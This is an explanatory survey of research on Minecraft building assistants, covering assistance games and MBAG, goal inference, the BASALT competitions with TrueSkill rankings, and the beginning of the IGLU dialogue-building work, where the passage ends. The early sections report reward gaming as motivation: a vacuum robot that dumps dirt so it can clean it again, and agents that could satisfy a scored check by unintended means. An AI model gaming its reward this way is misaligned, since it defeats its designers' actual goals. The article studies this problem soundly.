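# Minecraft assistants that help with unstated goals: BASALT, IGLU and assistance games

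## The problem of helping a builder who has not said what they want

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG) is a research environment in which an AI assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft but has no access to the plan. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced it along with an algorithm of the same name for training the assistant. In a video on the project page, a player outlines the foundation of a house on the ground. The player sees the finished house on screen as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant has only the blocks in the world, the positions of the two players and the record of what each has done. The assistant then starts to break the blocks inside the outline, and the two dig out the rest of the foundation together.

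Players in MBAG can move, place blocks and break blocks, but they cannot chat. The assistant could work out where to dig only from the outline and from patterns in the houses in its training data.

People who ask for help rarely say everything they want, and a program that optimises an incomplete description of their goal can go badly wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum-cleaning robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. In research on assistance, the designer instead leaves the goal out of the program, and the assistant has to learn enough about it while working to be useful.

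Minecraft, a multiplayer game in which people build with cubes on a three-dimensional grid, is a practical setting for this research. Many players already build together on shared servers, and *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (Szlam, Gray and colleagues, 2019) reported 91 million monthly players in October 2018. The researchers argued that the coarse grid and simple physics make moving, digging and building easy to script, so a study can focus on how an assistant learns what the player wants rather than on how it carries out the task. Players could build an enormous number of things, but nobody would ask for most arrangements of blocks, and an assistant can exploit that. Szlam and colleagues also hoped that people would enjoy playing with a half-finished assistant, which would make test subjects easier to find.

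### The assistance game

An assistance game is a two-player game in which a human and an assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows the goal it depends on. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the game has these parts:

- S, the set of states. In MBAG a state is the grid of blocks with the positions and inventories of both players.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the assistant. The R stands for "robot", the usual word in the older papers.
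- Θ, the set of possible goals. In MBAG each goal θ is one target house. The papers call θ the "reward parameters", because it can be anything that settles the reward. For a coding assistant it could be a set of tests that the program has to pass.
- p(s₁, θ), the prior: the probability distribution that supplies the starting state and the goal.
- p(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
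- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the shared reward. In MBAG a correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1.
- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less.

At every step both players choose an action, both receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. The human policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) has the goal as an input. The assistant policy πᴿ(aᴿ | h) does not; its input is the history h, meaning all states and actions up to the present. The quality of a pair of policies is their joint expected return,

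J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

where the sum runs over the steps t = 1, …, T of an episode and the expectation E averages over starting states, goals, the players' choices and chance events in the world.

The assistant needs the history because the current state can leave out evidence. If the player breaks a block that the assistant has just placed, the building looks as it did before, but the assistant now has good reason to think the block does not belong there.

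Making the human policy depend only on the state s and the goal θ is a simplification. Laidlaw and colleagues justify it by citing Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) for the existence of an optimal human policy of that form. But the corollary in that paper guarantees only an optimal pair of policies that depend on the current state and the assistant's belief about the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) therefore give the human policy that belief as an input in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. Without this input, a simulated human can remove a wrong block but cannot correct the assistant's wrong belief before it leads to one.

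The idea of an assistance game is older than the name. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, studied "hidden-goal" decision problems, in which an assistant observes a user's actions and must help without observing the user's goal. It drew on a 2007 conference paper of the same title, which described an "assistant POMDP", and on *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), by Fern and Tadepalli. In one test, students fetched objects on a small grid while an assistant opened doors for them, which cut the number of actions by more than half. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal. They objected that efficient behaviour is often a poor way to teach. For example, someone who wants a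 robot to learn to make coffee should show it where the spare coffee is, even though this isn't needed to make one cup quickly. Their "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" game therefore treats the human as a player with a reason to teach, whereas Fern and colleagues had modelled the human as part of the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues call both formulations "assistance games".

### What it means to solve the game

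Papers on assistance games use the word "solve" in two senses, and the claims made for AssistanceZero depend on which is meant. The first is to find an optimal pair, which is a human policy and an assistant policy that maximise J together. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) defines a solution this way, as do Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. The second is to find a best response, which is an assistant policy that maximises J against one particular human policy that the designer chooses in advance and does not change. AssistanceZero looks for a best response, but only an approximate one, because it finds its policy by training a neural network.

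In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot produce paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and only the human knows it. The human first makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot cannot distinguish this human from one who strongly prefers staples, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead gives up 0.02 by making one item of each kind, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

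In the optimal pair of policies that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, the human makes one of each item when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. (At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth as much as 51 items of each kind.) A human who works as if alone does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. An assistant trained as a best response to that solitary human would rarely encounter this signal in training, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to send it.

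The optimal pair requires the person to play the human half of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that computing the pair is not the same as "solving" the game, because the pair represents what the two could achieve if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, and nobody can program the person. Computing the pair is also hard, even in very short games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which each round consists of one human action and one reply by the assistant. It gives an efficient method that secures, over many rounds, about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the best pair's reward, and proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

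That one-reply game is easy to solve once the human policy is fixed. For each action the human might take, the assistant works out how likely each goal is and picks the reply with the highest average reward. The game becomes hard again when it lasts many steps.

### One builder and two possible houses

With a fixed human policy, the two-player game becomes a decision problem for the assistant alone, with the person as a part of the environment that behaves according to known probabilities. The next state depends on the assistant's action, a human action drawn from πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) and the rules of the world. The assistant can observe all of this except θ, which stays the same throughout the episode. A decision problem with a partly hidden state is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues call this one the assistance POMDP and credit Shah and colleagues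 (2020) with showing that solving it amounts to finding a best response. Fern and colleagues describe one ordinary decision problem for each possible goal, with the assistant in one of them but unable to observe which.

Suppose the builder wants one of two equally likely houses, one short and one long. The long house has the short one's foundation plus an extra strip at one end. A human model, a program that predicts or imitates what a person would do, supplies the fixed policy. In this model, when the outline reaches the corner of the short house, a builder of the long house continues straight with probability 0.8, and a builder of the short house does so by mistake with probability 0.2.

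Let b(θ) be the assistant's belief in a goal, that is, the probability it assigns to that goal. After each human action, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each goal by the probability of that action under the goal, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

b′(θ) = b(θ) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) / Σ b(θ′) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ′), where the sum runs over all goals θ′.

The player carries straight on, so the belief in the long house rises from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. If the player continues straight for another block and the same probabilities apply, it rises to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94.

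The assistant uses these beliefs to calculate the expected reward of each action. A correct dig earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so digging a block in the disputed strip has an expected reward of 2b − 1, where b is the belief in the long house. That is 0 at the start, 0.6 after one observation and about 0.88 after two. Digging a block that has to go in either case has an expected reward of 1 from the start. A good assistant therefore digs the common part of the foundation while it gathers evidence about the strip. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same point about MBAG, where digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the house and adding the final decorations takes a great deal. Once the safe work runs out, it is harder to decide when to act. *MindZero* (2026) describes this problem in a similar task with coloured blocks, where late inference limits the help an assistant can give,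 but a premature guess can do more harm than good if the assistant later has to change its mind.

This whole calculation depends on the human model. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how a reasonable-looking model can mislead, using a task with two target shapes, called A and B here.

For shape A, the only useful next block goes at the side of the partial structure. For shape B, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. In the model, the human builds as if alone and chooses at random between equally good blocks, so a block at the side has probability 1 under A and 1/2 under B. If the assistant initially gives A a probability of 1/4 and the human places a block at the side, that probability rises only to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375) = 0.4. The assistant still considers B more likely and completes it. A block on top would also have led the assistant to B, so a human who wants A has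 no move that prevents the mistake. This happens whenever the initial probability of A is below 1/3, regardless of how competent the human is in the model.

As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose modelling a human who anticipates how the assistant will interpret each move. When building B, this human puts the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side signals A. In the class of games they analyse, where one human action is enough to tell the goals apart, one round of this mutual adjustment produces an optimal pair of human and assistant.

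With two houses and a few steps, a computer can solve the assistance POMDP exactly. The exact method fails on larger problems because a full plan has to cover every possible history. If each player has ten actions, there are 100 combinations per step and 10²⁰ possible sequences after ten steps. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when actions have perfectly predictable effects. Such problems are among the hardest that can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for them. Fern and colleagues add that their proof uses rather pathological cases, in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing until it is too late, so the theorem alone does not show that helping with houses is hopeless. The more immediate obstacle in MBAG is the number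 of possible houses, which exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰, far too many for any computer to list a probability for each one.

Practical systems therefore use approximations. Fern and colleagues, for instance, score each action by its average value across all possible goals, weighted by each goal's current probability, as though all doubt about the goal would vanish after the next step. This takes little computation, but it assigns no value to an action whose only benefit is information.

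### Learning and search methods

Behaviour cloning (BC) uses supervised learning to train a network to predict the action a person took in a given situation. It needs no reward function. Its main weakness is that small errors accumulate, because one odd action leads to a situation that is rarer in the data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. The MBAG work uses BC to produce models of the human builder.

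Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also relies on imitation, but it starts from a network that has already learned to predict a large body of human-made material, a stage called pretraining. The designer then trains the network further on a smaller set of examples from experts in the role it will fill. For a chatbot these are well-written replies, and for an assistant in MBAG they are recordings of an experienced player helping someone else build.

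Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally follows pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. People judge the model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two. A reward function learned from those judgements then scores outputs in place of people, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model until its outputs score well. In RLHF, people rate outputs from outside the task, whereas in an assistance game the human acts in the same world as the assistant, and the reward depends on the human's actual goal.

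Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used in RLHF and elsewhere. It runs the current policy for many episodes, makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO is "model-free", meaning that it does not predict the consequences of an action before choosing it. It learns only from the reward that follows, so learning is slow when that reward depends heavily on chance or on somebody else's actions.

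Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks ahead by simulating many possible continuations from the current situation. It spends more simulations on the promising ones and averages the value that each first action leads to. AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go, combines this search with a neural network that suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. The search requires the state that follows each action and the reward the action earns, both of which the rules of chess supply. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the hidden goal, so a designer using MCTS has to find a way to predict both.

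### Three ways for a goal to reach the assistant

Information about the goal has to come from a person, whatever algorithm picks the actions. Researchers working in Minecraft have tried three ways of getting it. One is to let people judge the result. The MineRL BASALT competitions set tasks that are easy to describe but hard to score automatically, so human judges compare what the competing programs produce.

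People can also state the goal in words, as in the IGLU competitions. Szlam and colleagues give the example "build a tower 15 blocks tall and then put a giant smiley on top", which specifies the height but leaves the width, the material and the design of the smiley to the assistant. Assistants that use current language models still have to fill such gaps. In *Talking-to-Build* (2025), a player asked a language-model interface for a "puppy robot", which Minecraft does not have, and the system supplied a tame wolf with that name.

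The remaining way is to infer the goal from what the person does, as the assistant in MBAG has to. The builder can start digging without describing the house or rating the help, but the assistant depends on a good model of how people build.

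## Letting people judge the result: the MineRL BASALT competitions

BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, is a set of four Minecraft tasks that have no reward function. Each task consists of a short English description and a world to do it in. People watch videos of the agents (programs that control a player in the game) and decide which did better. The tasks run on MineRL, research software that lets a program play Minecraft. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, hosted competitions based on them in 2021 and 2022.

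Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) explained in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* that they left the reward out because an agent can often earn a high reward in a way its designer did not intend, as the vacuum-cleaning robot did. They wanted designers to convey their intentions through human feedback instead, which they defined broadly enough to include demonstrations. They also thought existing test games made this too easy. In many Atari games, an agent that does not play as intended soon dies, so even an agent driven only by curiosity, with no reward, tends to score well. Minecraft gives fewer hints about what the designer wants.

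### Four tasks and the trouble with scoring them

The 2022 competition gave agents between 3 and 12 minutes per task.

- In FindCave, the agent starts on open plains and has to walk into a natural cave. A program could check for darkness and rock overhead, but an agent can produce both by digging a hole, which the task forbids.
- In MakeWaterfall, the agent starts in the mountains with a bucket of water. It has to build a "beautiful" waterfall, move to a good viewpoint and end the episode, and its last view counts as a photograph. Flowing water is easy to detect, but a scenic view is not.
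- In CreateVillageAnimalPen, the agent has to fence in at least two animals of one kind beside a village house, with a gate for players and without harming the village. A program can count animals. Harm is harder, because the instructions only give examples, such as attacking villagers or taking animals from existing pens, and the designer would have to think of the rest.
- In BuildVillageHouse, the agent has to build a new house in the style of the village and in an appropriate place, again without doing harm, and then turn around slowly to show the walls and roof.

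Suppose a designer tries to write a reward for the house. A point for every block placed near the village path would reward a heap of planks. If the blocks also had to enclose a space with a roof and a door, the easiest solution would be a tiny cell. The designer could add points for similarity to the neighbouring houses, but then an exact copy would score highest, and the organisers told participants that they preferred slight deviations within the same style. The designer would still have to define an appropriate place for the house. An agent might also get matching materials by stripping a neighbour's wall, so the reward would need a penalty for harm, and the list of harms would be as open-ended as for the animal pen.

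MBAG avoids the problem because each goal is one exact house. In BASALT, many different houses would satisfy the description, and none of them has a blueprint.

### From the player's screen to a ranking

The 2021 agents saw the game from the player's viewpoint, received information about their inventory, and could craft an item with a single command. In 2022 the organisers moved to a simulator with the same view and controls as a human player. *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022), published by the competition's host platform, AIcrowd, explained that agents now had to open the inventory screen to craft. The agent received only the image and chose key presses and mouse movements 20 times a second.

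For each task, the organisers supplied recordings of people doing it, including the player's action at every step, and a baseline agent trained on them by behaviour cloning. The first baseline for the waterfall task walked towards existing waterfalls but rarely made one. Shah and colleagues suspected that this was because pouring water makes up a tiny fraction of the recorded actions.

Teams could use any method, including hand-written scripts. They could also use any kind of human feedback that someone who knew Minecraft could give after at most 30 minutes of instruction. They could not extract additional information from the simulator, even during training. For example, a team could not build a reward from simulator data showing whether the agent was in a village.

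Each team submitted one trained agent per task, together with the training code. To check for cheating, the organisers inspected the code of the leading entries and retrained the agents, using up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback for all four tasks together. The ranking was based on the submitted agents, not the retrained ones.

To rank the agents, the organisers ran them in test worlds and showed a judge two videos of different agents attempting the same task from the same starting point. The judge chose the better attempt or declared a draw. The TrueSkill rating system turned thousands of these judgments into scores.

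TrueSkill describes what it knows about each agent's skill by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which expresses the uncertainty. It assumes that an agent's performance in a match is its skill plus random variation with standard deviation β, and that the better performance wins. If draws are ignored, the winner's mean rises by σ²v/c, using the winner's σ, and the loser's mean falls by σ²v/c, using the loser's. The other quantities are

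c = √(2β² + σ²(winner) + σ²(loser)), t = (μ(winner) − μ(loser)) / c, v = φ(t) / Φ(t),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. The factor v is larger when the result is more surprising.

Suppose agents A and B both start with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.33, and β is 4.17. If A wins, c is 13.2 and v is 0.80, so A's mean rises by 4.2 to 29.2, B's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. A then loses to C, an agent that judges have seen many times. C has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 1. A's mean drops by 6.1 to 23.1, but C's rises by only 0.1, because the estimate of C's skill was already fairly certain. Under Elo, the older system from chess, C would gain exactly what A lost.

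To combine the tasks, the organisers converted each agent's TrueSkill mean x into (x − m) / max(s, 1), where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores on that task. Three agents with scores of 27, 25 and 23 would receive 1, 0 and −1. If they scored 25.2, 25.0 and 24.8, dividing by s would also give 1, 0 and −1, even though the agents are almost equal. The lower limit of 1 on the divisor gives them 0.2, 0 and −0.2 instead. The organisers then ranked the agents by their average over the four tasks.

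These scores are relative to the agents the judges compared, so a score of 0.7 in one year does not mean the same as 0.7 in another.

### The 2021 competition

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in 2021. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, reported these scores for the three prize-winners and the baseline:

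| 2021 entry | House | Animal pen | Waterfall | Cave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.06 | 0.15 | 2.81 | −0.23 | 0.67 |
| Obsidian | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.07 | 0.61 |
| NotYourRL | 0.03 | 1.59 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Baseline | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.43 | −0.26 | −0.21 |

KAIROS, a team mainly from the US Army Research Laboratory, combined learned parts with hand-written ones. One network learned to recognise twelve kinds of scene, such as caves, mountains and animals, from about 82,000 game images labelled by people. A second network learned to navigate by imitating the movements in the demonstrations. Human designers scripted most of the remaining behaviour, and a state machine, a set of rules for switching from one step to the next, determined which part controlled the agent. In the cave task, for example, a script ended the episode once the first network classified the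 agent as inside a cave with high confidence. KAIROS came first entirely because of its score on the waterfall task, and its average over the other three tasks was slightly below zero.

Obsidian's agent learned almost all of its behavior from demonstrations. The team used IQ-Learn, an algorithm that infers how valuable each action is in each situation, and gave the agent a network with memory. Memory helped it to swim, which takes the same action many times in a row, and to stay near a waterfall after making it. The team applied the same method to every task, changing mainly the available items, the size of the network and the length of training. It limited hand-engineering to steps such as simplifying the controls and preventing the agent from ending an episode unless it was confident. NotYourRL also submitted an agent trained by imitation, after a learned reward had failed to improve it.

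The three methods thus had different strengths, but nobody made much progress on the house task, where all scores lay between −0.12 and 0.18. Even in the cave task, the best agents succeeded far less often than people do. Judges called about 80 per cent of the comparisons a draw, and Shah and colleagues warned that another round of judging might reorder the top three.

Participation disappointed the organisers. About 300 people registered and made 271 submissions, while MineRL Diamond, a sister competition with a fixed reward function, had about 450 participants and 1,190 submissions. Only about five teams did more than modify the baseline. The retrospective suggests several causes. The submission system was awkward, and even the supposedly easy cave task was hard, which slowed experiments. Without a reward function, teams also struggled to know whether a change had helped. The public leaderboard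 was meant to help with this, but it had too few comparisons, and its order was completely different from the final one.

### The 2022 competition and Video PreTraining

In 2022 teams could start from Video PreTraining (VPT), an OpenAI model that had already learned to play Minecraft. Its developers trained a network to infer key presses and mouse movements from video, then used that network to label online recordings of people playing. VPT learned by behaviour cloning from 70,000 hours of these labelled recordings. The version examined in *Interpretability in Action* (2024) has 250 million parameters.

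Further behaviour cloning on a narrower set of recordings can improve such a model. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports that fine-tuning on videos of the early game led the agent to make 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but no new behaviour appeared. Fine-tuning instead on a set of contractors' recordings led the agent to start making wooden and stone tools.

Reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward was less straightforward, even for a well-defined objective like making a diamond pickaxe. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a failure called "phantom crafting", in which VPT's human-like habits did not overcome a misleading reward. The agent failed to actually craft items, so it did not learn the first steps towards a pickaxe. The problem disappeared when the developers started from a version of VPT specialised in the first minutes of play.

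The BASALT organisers supplied VPT and a baseline that fine-tuned it on each task's demonstrations. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the number of teams rose from 37 to 63 and submissions rose to 504. An introductory task with an ordinary reward probably contributed to the increase. All the agents could now get around the world, and they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The table shows the three winners, the two entries that used preference learning, and the agents and people included for comparison.

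| 2022 entry | House | Animal pen | Waterfall | Cave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | 1.11 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Voggite | −0.18 | −0.20 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.41 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.57 | −0.38 |
| Baseline | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.43 | −0.32 |
| Human 1 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.17 |
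| Human 2 | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 2.52 | 2.43 |
| Random actions | −1.16 | −1.14 | −1.29 | −1.80 | −1.35 |

The GoUp team, from the games company NetEase, noticed that every task involves walking around, finding a target, and then doing something there. The team used a fine-tuned VPT for walking around, networks trained on hand-labelled images for finding targets, and scripts for the rest. The labelled images included 10,000 for caves and 10,000 for flat ground.

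To build a house, GoUp's agent first looked for flat ground. A script tested the site by trying some movements and comparing the images before and after, and if necessary levelled it by digging or adding blocks. If that failed, the agent moved on. On a suitable site, the agent put up pillars, walls and a door using fixed sequences of actions written by its programmers, while an image-processing routine detected straight lines to keep it aligned. GoUp scored 1.11 on this task and no other entry scored above 0.04, but both human players did much better.

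UniTeam came second with a method that searched the demonstrations for the situation most similar to the current one and copied what the person did next. To compare situations, it used VPT to convert each one into a list of numbers. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps. The team's paper, *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), notes that every other entry based on learning scored lower.

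Voggite, which finished third, trained a small network on VPT's representation of the demonstrations and gave extra weight to rare actions. Its developer also hand-coded some of the points at which the agent moved to its next step. For instance, after pouring the water, the agent started climbing down to take the picture. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, says that the agent made a waterfall in many runs and built more consistently than the baseline. The judges' scores support the second claim for the house but not for the animal pen, where Voggite and the baseline scored almost the same.

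### Preference learning against imitation

Three prize-winning teams tried to use a learned reward in BASALT, as RLHF does. The usual way to fit one to people's choices between video clips is the Bradley–Terry model,

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the function predicts for the two clips. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the function until it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made.

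NotYourRL ran short of time in 2021 and generated the choices between clips automatically. Its program always ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The resulting reward model predicted the higher-ranked clip more than 80 per cent of the time in all four tasks, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent. The team suspected that the clips were easy to tell apart but conveyed too little about the task. A model can detect that a person is playing without detecting whether a waterfall is good. NotYourRL left the reward model out of its final entry. None of the top teams that year used live human feedback.

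KAIROS did so in 2022, replacing its scripted approach with Preference-Based IQ-Learning, which trains the agent both to imitate the demonstrations and to maximize a reward learned from people's choices between videos of the agent. KABasalt planned to pretrain its agent by imitation and then improve it with a reward model, and spent much of its effort making VPT compatible with existing reinforcement learning software. Both teams won research prizes, but the judges ranked their agents slightly below the imitation-only baseline. The differences, 0.04 and 0.06, are small enough to be noise.

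Members of KAIROS later returned to automatic preferences in *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023). Like NotYourRL, they inferred a reward by assuming that human demonstrations are always better than the agent's attempts. They tested the method on chopping wood in one fixed world, with at most four logs to collect, and allowed the agent only a few actions. They describe the results as competitive with imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning. But the number of logs is an exact measure of success, so the experiment does not show that the method can learn what makes a house fit its village.

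None of these attempts showed that preference learning improved results on the BASALT tasks. They were also weak tests of it, since one used no human choices and the two 2022 entries had to retrain with at most ten hours of feedback. Nobody published a comparison of the same agent trained with and without a substantial set of human preferences.

### What the judges rated

After the second competition, the organisers released its recordings and judgements as the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *BEDD* that it contains 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, with 26 million image-action pairs. At 20 steps a second, that is 361 hours, well short of the "over 600h" given in the organisers' retrospective. The players ended 95 per cent of the episodes themselves. The researchers count these episodes as successes, though they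 did not check every video for quality.

The other part of the dataset is 3,049 comparisons between 17 agents, two of which were human players drawn from the paper's authors. The 65 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had to pass a quiz on Minecraft. Collecting the judgements cost $14,849, or nearly $5 for each one the organisers kept.

For the village house, judges first noted whether each player had harmed the village. They then compared the two players on seven points:

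- the location of the house
- how much the structure looked like a house
- the removal or avoidance of unnecessary blocks
- the use of the right materials
- the match with the village's style
- the attractiveness of the house
- how human the player seemed

Finally, the judges named the better player overall, or a draw, and justified the choice in at least 100 characters. One judge preferred a player who had at least built a house, though with the wrong kind of block. About 44 per cent of the house comparisons ended in a draw, compared with 28 per cent for caves. Draw rates were lower than in 2021, perhaps partly because the judges were different. That first competition had used a small group of contractors.

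No artificial agent beat the human players on any point the researchers analysed. The detailed answers also revealed weaknesses that a success rate alone would miss. GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as reliably as people did, but judges rated its locations and pictures much lower. In the cave task, it searched sensible areas but often failed to find a cave, which suggests that its image recognition limited its performance.

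### Playing from pixels since 2022

There seems to have been no third BASALT competition. In a workshop version of the BEDD paper, Milani et al. (2024) still referred to two years of competitions.

Researchers still use the tasks. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, tested an agent called Mirror on them, alongside GoUp, UniTeam, KAIROS and several recent Minecraft models. Mirror uses a 14-billion-parameter video model to generate the next moments of a successful attempt, and a second network to choose actions meant to make the game match that video. The video model was trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft footage and then on the BASALT demonstrations. The second network starts with no knowledge of the controls and learns from the effects of its own actions, so it needs neither a reward nor recordings of which keys people pressed.

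After five hours of play per task, Mirror had the highest success rate at finding caves and making waterfalls. Ryu and colleagues say it also beat every method that does not rely on hand-written rules, but that comparison does not show whether it builds better in the village than GoUp's scripts. They believe no earlier agent made waterfalls through learned behaviour alone. Obsidian's agent had already learned to make them by imitation in 2021, but with simpler controls.

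Ryu and colleagues measured these success rates by checking whether the agent met objective criteria. BEDD's rules require human judges and TrueSkill, so the rates are not BASALT scores in the original sense. They are good evidence that an agent can now learn to pour water in a suitable place, but much weaker evidence that people would find the view attractive. No agent from 2025 or 2026 appears to have gone through the human comparisons, so nobody knows how much of the gap to human players remains.

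Most other recent research on playing from pixels also measures success at specified tasks. *OpenHA* (2025) tested agents on nearly 1,000 tasks in unseen worlds. Mirror obtained an iron pickaxe without rewards or recorded actions. When Ryu and colleagues trained it on recorded actions instead, it found diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer V4, an earlier agent. Researchers are also collecting training data across many games. In *AceAction-5M*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled a dataset from 42 games that includes 113 hours of the Minecraft play recorded for VPT.

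### An agent working alone

Better control of the game would help an assistant, but BASALT does not test assistance. The agent works alone, and the people who judge it never enter its world, so it gets no correction from them if it misplaces a wall while building and cannot learn from watching them build.

All agents and judges also work toward the same goal, set by one description, and the surrounding houses show the style that a new house should match. Judges can differ in taste, but the ranking pools their choices. In an assistance game, the goal can differ in every episode. A BASALT judge can call a house ugly or badly placed, but can't judge whether it is the house a particular person wanted. This also limits how useful BASALT results are for comparing RLHF with assistance games.

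In their proposal, Shah and the other organisers had hoped to go further, with agents on public Minecraft servers that would follow instructions in ordinary language, or work out what large project people were building and help with it. But the 2022 competition kept the original four tasks.

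## Stating the goal in words: the IGLU competitions and Minecraft dialogue

IGLU, short for Interactive Grounded Language Understanding, was a competition at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 for agents that build what a person describes. "Grounded" means the agent has to connect words like "left" and "tower" to places and objects in a world. One player, the architect, sees a target structure but cannot place blocks, so the architect sends text instructions to a builder who has the blocks but cannot see the target. The builder follows the instructions or asks what they mean.

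Every agent in BASALT worked from the same four descriptions, but in IGLU the description changes from game to game, so the agent has to work out from the words which structure the architect wants.

### The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus

Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier introduced the architect and the builder in 2019 with the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which contains 509 games, each played by two people. According to *NeurIPS 2021 Competition IGLU* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2021), 40 volunteers played the games over three weeks. The builder has 20 blocks in each of six colours and a building region 11 blocks wide, 11 deep and 9 high. The architect watches from behind and is invisible to the builder. The game is complete when the structure matches the target, regardless of its position in the region or the direction it faces.

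The conversations are harder to follow than a list of commands. Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAP v2* that architects constantly refer to things that do not exist yet. One architect asks for a yellow 6, and when the builder asks where it should start, the architect says it goes behind the 7, as seen by the builder. Architects also interrupt when a builder goes wrong. Some targets contain floating blocks, which the builder can only make by placing a temporary support and then removing it. The architect may mention only the floating block.

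A program that played a whole game would have to hold a conversation as well as build, so the researchers began with a smaller problem, builder action prediction, which they defined in 2020. A model receives the conversation and the structure so far and predicts which blocks the human builder placed or removed next. It chooses from 7,623 possible actions, because in each of the region's 1,089 cells it can place a block in one of six colours or remove one. The corpus provides 6,656 of these prediction problems. Each starts from what the human had built, so the model's mistakes don't carry over from one problem to the next, as they would in a live game.

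### Scoring a structure with F1

Researchers score the prediction with F1, a measure that IGLU later adopted for finished structures. Let A(H) be the set of changes the human made, leaving out any block that the human placed and then removed again, and let A(M) be the same set for the model. Then

precision P = |A(M) ∩ A(H)| / |A(M)|, recall R = |A(M) ∩ A(H)| / |A(H)|, F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision is the share of the model's changes that were right, and recall is the share of the human's changes that the model reproduced.

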